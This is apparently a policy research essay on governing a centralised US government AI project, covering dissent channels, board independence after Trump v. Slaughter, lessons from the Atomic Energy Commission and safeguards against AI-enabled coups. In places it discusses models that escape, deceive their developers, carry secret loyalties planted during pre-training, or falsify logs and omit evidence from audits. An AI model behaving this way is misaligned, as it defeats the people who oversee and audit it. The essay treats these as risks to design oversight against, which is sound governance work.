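Some concerns are too uncertain, or about problems that develop too slowly, to justify a halt. The board might accept the safety case while the engineer still thought it depended on a weak test. The engineer could then use a dissent channel, a formal route for staff to object to a decision. Some agencies only require managers to receive the objection. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a process that requires objections to be resolved, like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. There, a three-person panel, ideally made up of experts from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the objection, and the employee can appeal.

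Members of the audit team could sit on the AI project's panel. Someone else could present the case to keep the engineer anonymous, but in a small team a manager might easily guess who had seen the test.

Anonymity matters because some agencies have punished dissenters despite rules against it. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases, has called legal protection for people who use dissent channels "untested". A separate law protects contractors' employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but an engineer who thought there was a 2% chance of the model escaping could have trouble proving that the danger was specific.

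Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress name dissent channels in the Whistleblower Protection Act. Congress could also protect anyone who discloses information that they reasonably believe would make a catastrophe less likely.

Whistleblower protection would also depend on where the government put the project. The ordinary whistleblower statutes exclude the staff of intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency, who have separate rules and generally can't sue over retaliation. Wherever they worked, employees who gave classified test results to a newspaper could face prosecution. Employees with concerns would therefore need someone outside the project who had a security clearance and a reason to take them seriously.

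### The board's powers and members

An act of Congress would give the board the power to approve or forbid training a large model at a new level of compute and using a model for particular kinds of research. The board could also demand reports and would have the same access to data centres, information and people as on-site contractors. Simple majorities would decide reversible matters, such as adopting a new test.

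Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilians to lead the board and technical experts to be full members. In 1945 a panel of four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb, but the physicists had no vote. Her preferred model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. The President appoints up to five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. By law they must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of suitable people. That board can only make recommendations, which the Energy Department must answer but need not accept. The NRC's five-member commission is a closer model for a board with binding power.

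Defining an expert on AI risk would be harder. A survey of 111 AI experts found that most had not heard of basic concepts of catastrophic risk, so a long publication record in machine learning may be weak evidence of a candidate's fitness. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation or from independent groups such as METR, which tests frontier models. The pool of candidates is small, and the project would want to hire many of them itself.

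She would confine the board to technical safety as far as possible, partly to limit the board's power. It could stop a model that might escape, but it would have little say over officials who wanted to use an obedient model against their political opponents. She leaves that danger out of her paper, except to ask the government to plan for an attempted coup within the project. Her plan is therefore mainly a safeguard against accidents, and it would also need rules on who may command the AI systems.

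### Whether the President could dismiss the board

A board that can stop the President's project needs members who do not fear dismissal. The U.S. Supreme Court made that much harder to arrange on 29 June 2026, when it decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, without giving any of the reasons that the statute required. Six of the nine justices held that he could do so, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect members of such commissions from dismissal.

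The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it on his behalf. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and the Court counted all of these as executive power. The three dissenters replied that the Constitution has no general provision on removing officials and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

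The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) cautions that the justices ruled only on the FTC, but considers similar protections elsewhere to be on "precarious legal footing". The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) goes further and treats the NRC as now an ordinary executive agency. That is probably right, because the NRC also makes rules and issues licences. Trump had already dismissed one NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Hanson was the first commissioner dismissed by a president since the agency began in 1975.

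A court would very likely let the President dismiss the AI board's members at will. The board might argue that it differs from the FTC because much of the Court's opinion concerns power over private parties, whereas the board would mostly restrain the government itself. But deciding whether a federal programme may train its next model is part of running that programme, and it would be hard to argue that the President lacks control over a programme with military uses.

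Copying the Federal Reserve, the central bank, would not help, because a new AI board would lack its history. On the same day, Ballotpedia reports, the Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook could stay on the Federal Reserve's board while her lawsuit continued. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Court upheld the protection of the bank's governors because of the bank's distinct history, which the justices trace to the early national banks.

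The U.S. Supreme Court left a little room for Congress to protect members of bodies that only investigate and inform from dismissal, since such bodies might not exercise executive power. The National Law Review describes this room as narrow. If it exists, Congress may have to choose between a board that can stop training and a board whose members are safe from dismissal. Congress could also create one of each. The President could dismiss members of the board with power to stop training at will, and a separate investigative office would tell Congress when the President had dismissed them for voting no.

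Congress could put that office in the legislative branch, alongside its audit agency, GAO. The President cannot dismiss GAO's head. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom only Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so such an office could expose a dangerous training run but not stop it.

Congress could instead set up a company outside the government, with a mostly private board like Comsat's. The courts would probably not treat a project as private if the government controlled it and used it for national defence. Making the directors more independent would also make it less of a government project.

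### Voting rules that outlast a dismissal

The President still needs the Senate to fill the seats. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use this by requiring a minimum number of members to be present for a decision, or a supermajority so that at least one member from outside the President's party had to agree.

The exact wording matters a lot. Suppose the engineer halts training, three of the five board members want to resume it, and the President then dismisses the two who object.

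| Voting rule | With all five members | After the dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the members in office must approve a restart | Training stays stopped | Training resumes |
| Four members must approve a restart | Training stays stopped | Training stays stopped until the Senate confirms a new member who approves |
| A majority must approve a longer pause | Training resumes | Training resumes |

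Under the four-vote rule, the President gains nothing by dismissing critics before finding acceptable replacements. The rule suits Hastings-Woodhouse's plan because her board's main role is giving the permission required for dangerous steps, and a depleted board can't give it. The statute would also have to bar the President from filling the seats with temporary members.

The four-vote rule should not apply to halts, or a President could dismiss most of the board and leave nobody able to stop the project. One remaining member should be able to keep a pause in force. However, a hostile Senate could then stall the project by refusing to confirm anyone, which people who fear delay more than accidents would find unacceptable.

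Congress could also make the project's authority depend on the board's independence. A clause in the founding statute would end the project's authority to train new models if a court struck down the board's protection from dismissal, until Congress passed another law. Judges who find such a protection unconstitutional usually strike out only that part of the law, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Slaughter*. The agency then keeps all its powers and the President gains control of them. With the clause, a President would have a reason to leave the protection alone.

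None of this physically prevents the President from ordering staff to resume without a vote. Congress could forbid spending on any training run the board had not approved, which would expose officials to penalties for breaking budget law. But prosecuting them would be up to the Justice Department, which answers to the President.

Staff who refused the order might have less protection than before. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the commentator Metzger, who called the *Slaughter* opinion "exceptionally broad" and noted that it made no exception for the laws that protect civil servants from arbitrary dismissal. She added that other precedents still protect them. The engineer in the example might therefore be safer as a contractor's employee than as a civil servant, at least from direct action by the President.

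The Regulatory Review suggests that courts, insurers, Congress and the nuclear industry itself can partly make up for a regulator's lost independence. Most of them would be less help with a secret AI project. Courts can review an unsafe reactor licence if someone challenges it, but outsiders can't challenge a decision they have never heard of. Nuclear operators must carry private insurance, and careless operators may face higher premiums, whereas the government usually bears its own losses. Congress could still act, but only on what it knows about the project.

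### Who outside the project would find out

Almost all the reports described so far would stay within the executive branch. The President might learn from an urgent message, within minutes, that a model could break into protected networks. The President could see that ability as a weapon as well as a danger, and Congress might not see the message at all.

For outside reporting, Hastings-Woodhouse relies mainly on inspectors general, who audit federal agencies from within and can demand records. If the Defense Department ran the project, the department's inspector general would report to Congress twice a year, and the public would receive an unclassified version within another 60 days. She also proposes a special inspector general with AI expertise, like those Congress created to audit the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue.

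An ordinary report covers six months. The inspector general then has a month to send it to the department, which has another month to send it to Congress. Congress might not learn of a test result from 1 April until the end of November, and the public might not learn of it until the end of January. Inspectors general can report serious problems sooner, and the department then has seven days to forward the report. However, the Secretary of Defense may stop an investigation to protect military plans or intelligence, as long as Congress is told why. The President can also dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed about 17 of them in January 2025.

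Under a better rule, a small group in Congress would receive every report of a listed capability on the same day as the President. Secrecy alone is no reason to withhold the reports, since Congress gave one of its committees a broad legal right to information about atomic energy in 1946.

If outside experts such as METR's staff joined the board, they would become insiders, bound by the project's secrecy rules and perhaps loyal to it. Congress could instead give several outside organisations security clearances and let them repeat the project's tests. These organisations would report to the board and Congress at the same time, so that the project could not hide a bad result.

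The public needs less detail. The project could publish the number of halts, the board's votes and the risk team's estimate of the chance of catastrophe without explaining how to build the model. China might learn something about the project's progress even from these numbers, so a short delay would be reasonable. A plan in which the project reports mostly to the people who command it does not give outsiders the broad information that Hadshar and Davidson wanted.

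### State laws for private developers

Private developers already have some duties of this kind. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to AGORA's copy of the Californian law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

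| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
| Report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Summarise catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
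| Recipient of incident reports and summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

Goodwin (2025) notes that SB 53 also extends whistleblower protection. New York's final text has neither that protection nor the outside audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

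The engineer's discovery would probably not count as a critical safety incident in either state. Most of the definition requires actual harm. A model's deception of its developer can also qualify, but not if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. The result might appear in the next quarterly summary, which state officials would keep confidential. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan is much stricter here, because it requires a report for a dangerous ability alone.

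A federal project would escape most of these duties. New York defines a developer as a person or a nongovernmental body. California's chapter does not define "person", but both laws exclude the federal government's lawful activity from what counts as catastrophic risk. The strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a project funded by appropriations might have no revenue. States also can't directly regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress agrees. That limit holds whatever definitions a state legislature chooses, so it would also apply to Illinois' SB 315.

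A company running the project under contract would fit the definitions better. But it could argue that state rules interfered with federal work, and federal secrecy law would prevent it from sending classified test results to a state office. Both states also let developers remove material from published documents to protect national security, and the contractor would have to describe the removals only as far as security allowed.

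Davidson's division of labour would create another gap. Both laws apply to a person who has used the required computing power to train a frontier model. A company that only fine-tuned the Pre-Training Project's models might use far less. The project would be exempt because it was federal, and the companies might be exempt because the project had done the pre-training, so centralising a country's AI development could leave no one covered by its transparency laws.

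The White House has also tried to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, IAPP reports. A federal statute would be a sounder basis for duties on a federal project. One possible starting point is a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025. According to CIO Dive, it would require frontier developers to take part in an evaluation programme at the Energy Department. If that department also ran the AI project, it would be evaluating its own work. Congress would have to name the project as a covered developer, drop any test based on revenue, and send the results to people with security clearances who worked for neither the project nor the President.

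## The Atomic Energy Commission: oversight of a secret government monopoly

From 1946 to 1977, the eighteen members of Congress on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a legal right to information about the country's secret nuclear programme. The committee oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the bombs, factories and laboratories of the Manhattan Project, which had built the first atomic weapons during the Second World War. The AEC had no domestic rival to restrain it, so restraint depended on rules and on people willing to use them.

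### The act of 1946

The first plan would have kept the programme close to the army. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a study of the Joint Committee, describes a bill the War Department drafted in 1945 to create a powerful commission whose members the President would have had little power to dismiss. President Truman asked Congress to pass such a law, then privately withdrew his support because the bill gave away too much of his authority.

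Senator Brien McMahon's bill to create the commission replaced the earlier May-Johnson bill. Representative Clare Boothe Luce said many House members disliked the commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" but feared for national security without it. The House passed McMahon's bill 256 to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. President appointed five commissioners with the Senate's consent and chose one as chairman. He could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court struck down the same limit for the Federal Trade Commission in 2026.

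The AEC owned all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and nearly all the plants that produced it. The act exempted research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. A law centralising AI would need a similar exemption so that a university could legally train a small model. The threshold for computation would need regular revision, like the cap on the companies' own training, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly. Whoever revised the threshold could use it to shut down harmless work.

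Two committees advised the commissioners. Officers on the Military Liaison Committee could object to a decision and have the heads of their departments take the dispute to the President. Wellerstein (2018), in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, calls the President the authorised mediator between the civilian and military sides. The nine civilian experts on the General Advisory Committee could only advise. Contractors such as General Electric and the University of California ran most of the plants and laboratories.

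The act also put information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material and using it to generate power into a category called Restricted Data. This information was secret from the moment anyone produced it, without the official decision ordinarily needed to make a document secret, and stayed secret until the AEC decided that publishing it would do no harm. The AEC therefore decided whether to release information that might embarrass it.

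### The Joint Committee's powers

During the war, four committee chairmen approved the Manhattan Project's money, which the administration hid in the budgets of several agencies. The Joint Committee put this kind of arrangement into law and widened it. Each chamber supplied nine members, and no more than five of them could come from the same party.

The 1946 act required the AEC to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed". The AEC therefore had to volunteer what it knew, not just answer questions. This duty had the force of law, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the AEC might have ignored the same words in a mere resolution of Congress. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other agency to answer the committee's questions about atomic energy.

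The Joint Committee's knowledge was more useful because it also had power over legislation. Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee, which sent the same report to both chambers. The House and Senate normally appoint a conference committee to settle their differences over a bill, but between 1958 and 1977 only four of the AEC's annual authorisation bills needed one, and each time its members came from the Joint Committee. The Joint Committee employed about 20 staff, while most committees were limited to four professionals and six clerks. In 1954 Congress began to require a yearly law authorising the AEC's new construction, and in 1963 it extended the requirement to all of the AEC's work.

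From 1951 the AEC also had to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait before acting on them, for example 30 days before giving restricted data to another country. These "legislative vetoes" let Congress block an executive decision without the President's signature, until the Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 1983. Congress may still require an agency to report a decision and wait. For an AI project, a 30-day wait before a large training run would give Congress time to object publicly or threaten to cut the project's budget, but Congress would have to pass a law to stop the run.

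The committee enforced its right to information. When Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman from 1953, withheld material, arguing that he was also the President's confidential adviser, Senator Clinton Anderson led a long fight against him. Strauss declined another term in 1958. Anderson again led the opposition the following year, when the Senate refused to confirm Strauss as Secretary of Commerce. Strauss's successor at the AEC, John McCone, won confirmation only after assuring the committee that he shared its view of how to run the agency. He later sided with the committee even against the President's budget policy.

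An AI project's director would probably take a congressional committee seriously if it could end the director's career. But the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's power to do this depended on its members agreeing. In 1973 another AEC chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganised the staff without the approval the committee expected, and succeeded because its members disagreed about whether to resist.

### How the overseers became advocates

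The Joint Committee used its powers mostly to expand the atomic programme. In a 1961 study, Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal found that it was fairly passive until late 1949 and then pushed a cautious AEC to expand. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that had only the right to advise, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. McMahon, who by then chaired the Joint Committee, which wrote the AEC's laws, campaigned for the bomb. Truman ordered work on it in January 1950.

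Senator Stuart Symington joined the committee in 1971 and was shocked by how closely it worked with the AEC and the Pentagon. The influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear submarine programme, disturbed him most. Craig Hosmer, a committee member, had complained in 1960 that the committee and the AEC sometimes seemed to have only a vague idea of which decisions belonged to which body. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

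The committee's structure probably encouraged this. Members had no term limits and did not have to give up another assignment to serve, so those who liked the subject could stay for decades. Because other committees could not see the restricted data, members' influence in Congress grew with the programme they oversaw, and shrinking it would have made the committee less important.

The arrangement also suited the AEC. In the 1950s Senator Mike Mansfield wanted a similar joint committee for the CIA. According to the CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, he argued that trusted members' knowledge of the atomic programme gave Congress and the public confidence in it, and that sporadic investigations did not threaten the programme's security. The CIA replied that it needed too little legislation to keep such a committee busy. It objected that the committee's staff would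 have nothing to do except continually review the CIA's plans and operations, though an outsider would want roughly that kind of review.

Hadshar and Davidson argue for competition because someone might drop a single project's rules. The Joint Committee's right to information, however, stayed in force for 31 years, and the AEC mostly respected it. Oversight failed because the committee was unwilling to use what it learned against the programme. Most of its members had staked their reputations on the AEC's success, whereas a rival company would have profited from exposing a dangerous reactor or a wasteful weapon.

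### Private reactors, then private fuel

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* opened part of the monopoly by letting private companies build and own reactors under AEC licences, though the government still owned the fuel. A 1964 law allowed private ownership of the fuel, and from 1969 electricity companies could pay a government plant to enrich their own uranium (raise the share of the type that sustains a chain reaction).

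| Part of the industry | 1946 | After 1954 | After 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Government only | Private companies, under licence | Private companies, under licence |
| Nuclear fuel | Government owns it | Government owns it and leases it out | Private companies may own it |
| Enrichment plants | Government only | Government only | Government, selling a service |
| Nuclear weapons | Government only | Government only | Government only |

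This division resembles Davidson's Pre-Training Project. The state kept enrichment, the expensive and dangerous step, and private companies sold the result to the public. The government kept control of enrichment until 1998, when it privatised the corporation that ran the plants, so such a division can last for decades.

Nuclear fuel was easier to hand over than model weights would be. Ordinary reactor fuel is too weakly enriched to make a bomb, so a thief would still need an enrichment plant. Inspectors can also detect missing fuel by weighing and counting it. Stolen model weights can be used immediately, and inspectors would find nothing missing if the thief had taken a copy.

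### Promoting and regulating reactors

The 1954 act made the AEC responsible for encouraging private nuclear power and for deciding whether each reactor was safe. These duties soon conflicted over a reactor that a group of companies wanted to build near Detroit. In June 1956 the AEC's committee of safety experts reported that there was too little evidence that the reactor could operate there without danger to the public. The AEC kept the report confidential and issued a construction permit in August.

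Congress learned of the warning because Thomas Murray, a commissioner who had fallen out with Strauss, mentioned it at a hearing. Members of the Joint Committee protested, and in 1957 Congress made the safety committee permanent and required it to publish its reports on reactor applications. Part of the Detroit reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without harming the public.

The Joint Committee favoured nuclear power, so it deserves credit for still forcing the AEC to publish unwelcome advice. But it needed a dissenter at the top of the agency to do so. A dissenter was more likely among five separately appointed commissioners than in an agency with a single head. This is a reason to put several people in charge of an AI project, even if they decide more slowly.

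The 1954 act also provided for hearings and judicial review in licensing, so people who lived near a planned reactor could challenge it. By the early 1970s, as more reactors came into operation, safety groups were arguing that an agency could not fairly judge the industry it was supposed to promote. Some members of the Joint Committee had come to share their doubts.

In 1974 President Ford signed a law abolishing the AEC. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing civilian reactors, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, promotion and weapons. But the weapons plants, the most secret part of the programme, mostly continued to regulate themselves, and no independent body oversaw their safety until Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988.

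A centralised AI project would look more like the weapons plants than the nuclear power stations. The companies that fine-tuned its models could have an independent regulator, as the electricity companies did. For pre-training, Congress would have to require one part of the government to regulate another, because secret programmes have usually been left to supervise themselves.

The Joint Committee did not last long after the AEC. In October 1974 the House gave its Interior Committee oversight of civilian nuclear energy, and other committees took over other nuclear issues. In 1977, liberal Democrats who wanted slower nuclear development and more attention to health and the spread of weapons got the Joint Committee abolished. The law that abolished it and reassigned its functions took effect that September (U.S. Congress, 1977). Under *42 USC 2258*, references to the Joint Committee in other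 laws now mean whichever House and Senate committees have jurisdiction. More members can therefore ask about nuclear matters, though no single committee has a complete view of them.

### What secrecy hid from Congress and the public

Symington had joined the Joint Committee because he could not get information anywhere else. He had served for 18 years on the Armed Services Committee and was a senior member of the Foreign Relations Committee. According to a 1973 newspaper account that the Congressional Research Service cites, he still did not know how many atomic weapons the military had, where it kept them or how the Pentagon bought them. The military had refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it kept atomic weapons overseas.

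A secrecy rule that lets only a few legislators see secret information can keep the others ignorant, and those few have a reason to support the rule. After 1954 the Joint Committee could also classify information it produced itself. Members of Congress who disagreed with the committee's advice on a bill could not check the facts behind it.

The public knew far less. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working with the Manhattan Project and then the AEC injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains and excretes it. Most of the injections took place before the AEC existed. The results helped set safety limits for workers in the weapons plants. There is little evidence that the doctors told the patients what they were receiving.

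AEC officials knew about the human experiments by early 1947. That April, one of them ordered staff to keep documents about the experiments secret if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits, reasons unrelated to defence. The AEC had to keep the Joint Committee fully informed without being asked, but the committee was only months old and could hardly notice what the agency chose to leave out.

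The story came out slowly, mostly through people who did not depend on the AEC. A House subcommittee under Edward Markey published a report on radiation experiments in 1986, to little effect. In November 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, identified several of the patients after years of work. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began opening the files the next month. In 1994 President Clinton appointed an advisory committee, which reported in 1995, nearly half a century after the experiments and after the patients had died.

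An AI project could hide its mistakes in the same way. A test result showing that a model had deceived its operators might both reveal real secrets about how the model works and embarrass the people who built it, so an official could cite secrecy to avoid embarrassment. President Obama's 2009 classification rules forbid officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. To enforce such a ban, Congress would need a reviewer outside the project who could read the unredacted record and order its release. Congress could also require the project to publish its accident records by a set date unless that reviewer agrees to a delay.

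### The proposal for a joint select committee on AI

In late 2026, the idea of one committee for a dangerous technology returned. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, proposes such a committee to deal with automated AI research and development, in which AI systems improve AI. It calls the potential threat serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

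*Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from Senator Ruben Gallego's office, announced a letter asking for a Senate-only committee on AI from the start of the next Congress. House Democrats were considering a House committee, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, which adds that earlier working groups and committees on AI had produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps. In November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to legislate quickly, the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

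"Joint" means that members come from both chambers, as they did on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. "Select" usually means that the committee is temporary, covers one subject, and has whatever powers its founding measure grants. Such a committee is usually much weaker than the atomic committee was.

| | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Typical joint select committee |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute | Usually a resolution of both chambers |
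| Duration | No end date | A fixed term |
| Power over bills | Received every bill on its subject and reported it to both chambers | Usually investigates and recommends |
| Information | Agencies had a legal duty to volunteer it | Requests and hearings, with subpoenas if Congress grants them |
| Secret material | Privileged access to restricted data | Depends on clearances and on the executive's cooperation |

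Congress can give a select committee more power. In 2011 it created one by statute to reduce the federal deficit and guaranteed that both chambers would vote on any bill the members agreed on, but they failed to agree on one.

The choice between a statute and a resolution matters more in 2027 than it did in 1946. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes President Trump's resistance to anything that might hinder the AI industry. He can veto a statute, but not a resolution that only creates a committee. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* puts the Democrats' new strength at 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to end debate on a resolution. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up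 to 40 in the House.

So Congress could probably create the committee more easily than it could require anyone to keep the committee informed. Wiblin thinks mandatory reporting of AI incidents to Congress might attract enough votes in both parties to survive a veto, though he is unsure. He also suggests using bills that Congress must pass to keep the government running. If the President wanted a centralised project, he would need Congress to fund it, and that would be the best time to require the project to keep the committee informed, as the AEC had to. Congress created the AEC and its oversight committee in the same act in 1946.

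A joint committee would still need safeguards against its own leaders. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, quote Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complaining that its chairman had kept the committee out of interviews with Nvidia's chief executive and general counsel about export controls on AI chips, although its members received regular intelligence briefings on the subject. On an AI committee, the senior member of each party could have an equal right to see documents and call witnesses, so that a chairman friendly to the project could not withhold information from the other party.

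Term limits would make members less likely to grow attached to the project, but they would also remove people who had learned the subject. The Senate dropped its eight-year limit for the Intelligence Committee in 2004 after the 9/11 Commission argued that members needed more time to build expertise. Congress could instead let members stay and give the same access to a second committee, one responsible for civil liberties or consumer protection, whose members would gain nothing from a larger AI programme. The second committee should see the same classified reports but have no part in writing the project's budget.

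## Limits on who may command the project's AI systems

In September 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's counsel, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the Internal Revenue Service, a list of hundreds of supporters of Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury Secretary, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked it in his safe and later gave it to a congressional committee. Congress learned of the request only afterwards. Dean failed because he needed other people to carry out the request.

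If AI systems did a tax service's work, an official who gave it an improper order might need hardly anyone's cooperation. Suppose each person needed to carry out such an order has an independent 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. If the order requires 20 people, the chance that all of them go along is about 12%. If it requires three, the chance is about 73%. Real refusals are not independent, because people watch what their colleagues do, but an order that needs fewer people will still usually meet less resistance.

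### Three risk factors

*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three risk factors that could help a small group seize power. A single project could strengthen all three.

An AI workforce loyal to an institution's leaders would follow illegal orders that soldiers and officials could refuse. If several companies supplied the government, a leader would have to get each of them to build this obedience into its systems. With a single project, one decision about training could affect every department.

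Secret loyalties are harder to notice, because a system that has one behaves normally most of the time. A few insiders could plant such a loyalty without the institution's leaders knowing, and AI systems that help train their successors might pass it on. Under the Pre-Training Project, every company would build its products on the same models, so a loyalty planted during pre-training could reach all of those products.

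The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities, such as hacking or strategic planning. With no domestic rival, a single project's leaders could use these capabilities in ways nobody outside it is equipped to detect or resist.

Davidson and his co-authors advise governments to centralise AI development only if necessary to reduce other risks, and to design any single project to resist coups. Keeping human staff in sensitive roles would preserve some of the protection that comes from people's ability to refuse orders, though the project would work more slowly.

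### Who enforces each safeguard

The table lists five safeguards against these risks. Each needs an enforcer, and sometimes the enforcer is the person the safeguard should restrain.

| Safeguard | Who enforces it | If the enforcer is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules of use | The project's director, and the courts if the rules are in a statute | Outside inspectors compare the published rules with the instructions the systems actually receive |
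| Approval by several officials for sensitive tasks | The officials, with software that waits for all of them | An approver whom the President cannot dismiss, such as a judge, has to agree |
| Records open to inspectors | An inspector general | Congress's audit agency, GAO, holds a second copy |
| Audits of training for secret loyalties | An audit team inside the project | Outside auditors choose their own samples of the data and models |
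| Equal access for Congress, courts and outside auditors | Congress, through the project's budget | Recipients test whether their version matches the one the project uses |

Rules of use state who may instruct the project's AI systems and for what purposes. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that government AI should not serve partisan interests, that armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, and that no one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. A centralised project would make the rule about suppliers less effective, because every supplier would depend on the same pre-trained model.

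Requiring several approvals helps only if the approvers owe their jobs to different people. The President can probably dismiss most senior executive officials, so three of them may offer little more protection than one. Judges are safer because they have life tenure. Since 1978 a special court of such judges has ruled on applications for secret intelligence surveillance. It usually hears only the government's side and has approved the great majority of applications, so judges may not refuse often. But having to apply to a judge at least forces officials to put their reasons in writing and sign them.

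Records should include every request, who made it, its approvals, the model version and what the model did. Separate software should write these records, because a disloyal model could falsify its own account. People could read only a small share of them. If an official made 50 improper requests in a year and inspectors read a random 1% of all records, the inspectors would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of those requests.

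Inspectors with capable AI could screen every record, which is one reason to give them equal access to the project's models. But one of those models might share the secret loyalty the inspectors are looking for and leave out the incriminating entries. Inspectors should therefore check its work with a model from another developer or one built before the project, even if that model is less capable.

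### Keeping the project apart from the White House

Hadshar and Davidson's idea of limiting how closely the project works with the rest of the government needs a specific rule, and a 1998 tax law provides a model. The law makes it a crime for the President, the Vice President, their staff and most cabinet secretaries to ask the tax service to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. A tax employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general. Because the request itself is a crime, people can object before the tax service acts on it.

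Congress could similarly ban political officials from asking the project to investigate or influence named people. The White House would send any other requests in writing through one office, and nobody could work for both the White House and the project. Ordinary departments would buy AI from the licensed companies, so the project would have fewer reasons to deal with political officials.

The armed forces and intelligence agencies would still want direct access to the best models, and a broad exception for them could make the separation meaningless. A law that barred the President from directing a federal defence programme would also probably fail in court, though a ban on directing it for particular purposes has a better chance. Even the tax law exempts the Attorney General, who may have good reasons to ask about a suspect, but an Attorney General friendly to the President could use the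 same exemption to make improper requests.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

A private supplier can refuse some uses by contract, as Anthropic tried to do in its dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. A government-owned project would have no such supplier, so any refusal would have to come from its own staff or systems. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose AI agents that are loyal to the people they work for but refuse to take illegal actions for them. They contrast such an agent with an "AI henchman", which would obey the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble.

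In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the law impose duties on AI agents directly, without giving them the rights of a person. They stress that an agent should obey the law even when instructed not to. Before an agent could do sensitive government work, it would have to reach a minimum score on tests of whether it obeys the law.

O'Keefe and colleagues use the example of a prison to explain why lawsuits after the event are not enough. A warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him, and the state will probably pay. But if an AI agent runs the prison and deceives the medical staff in the same way, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the relevant statute allows suits only against a "person", the staff did not know about the deception,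 and the state may be immune.

More than forty scholars discussed the proposal in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants disagreed about much, but few disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters government employees.

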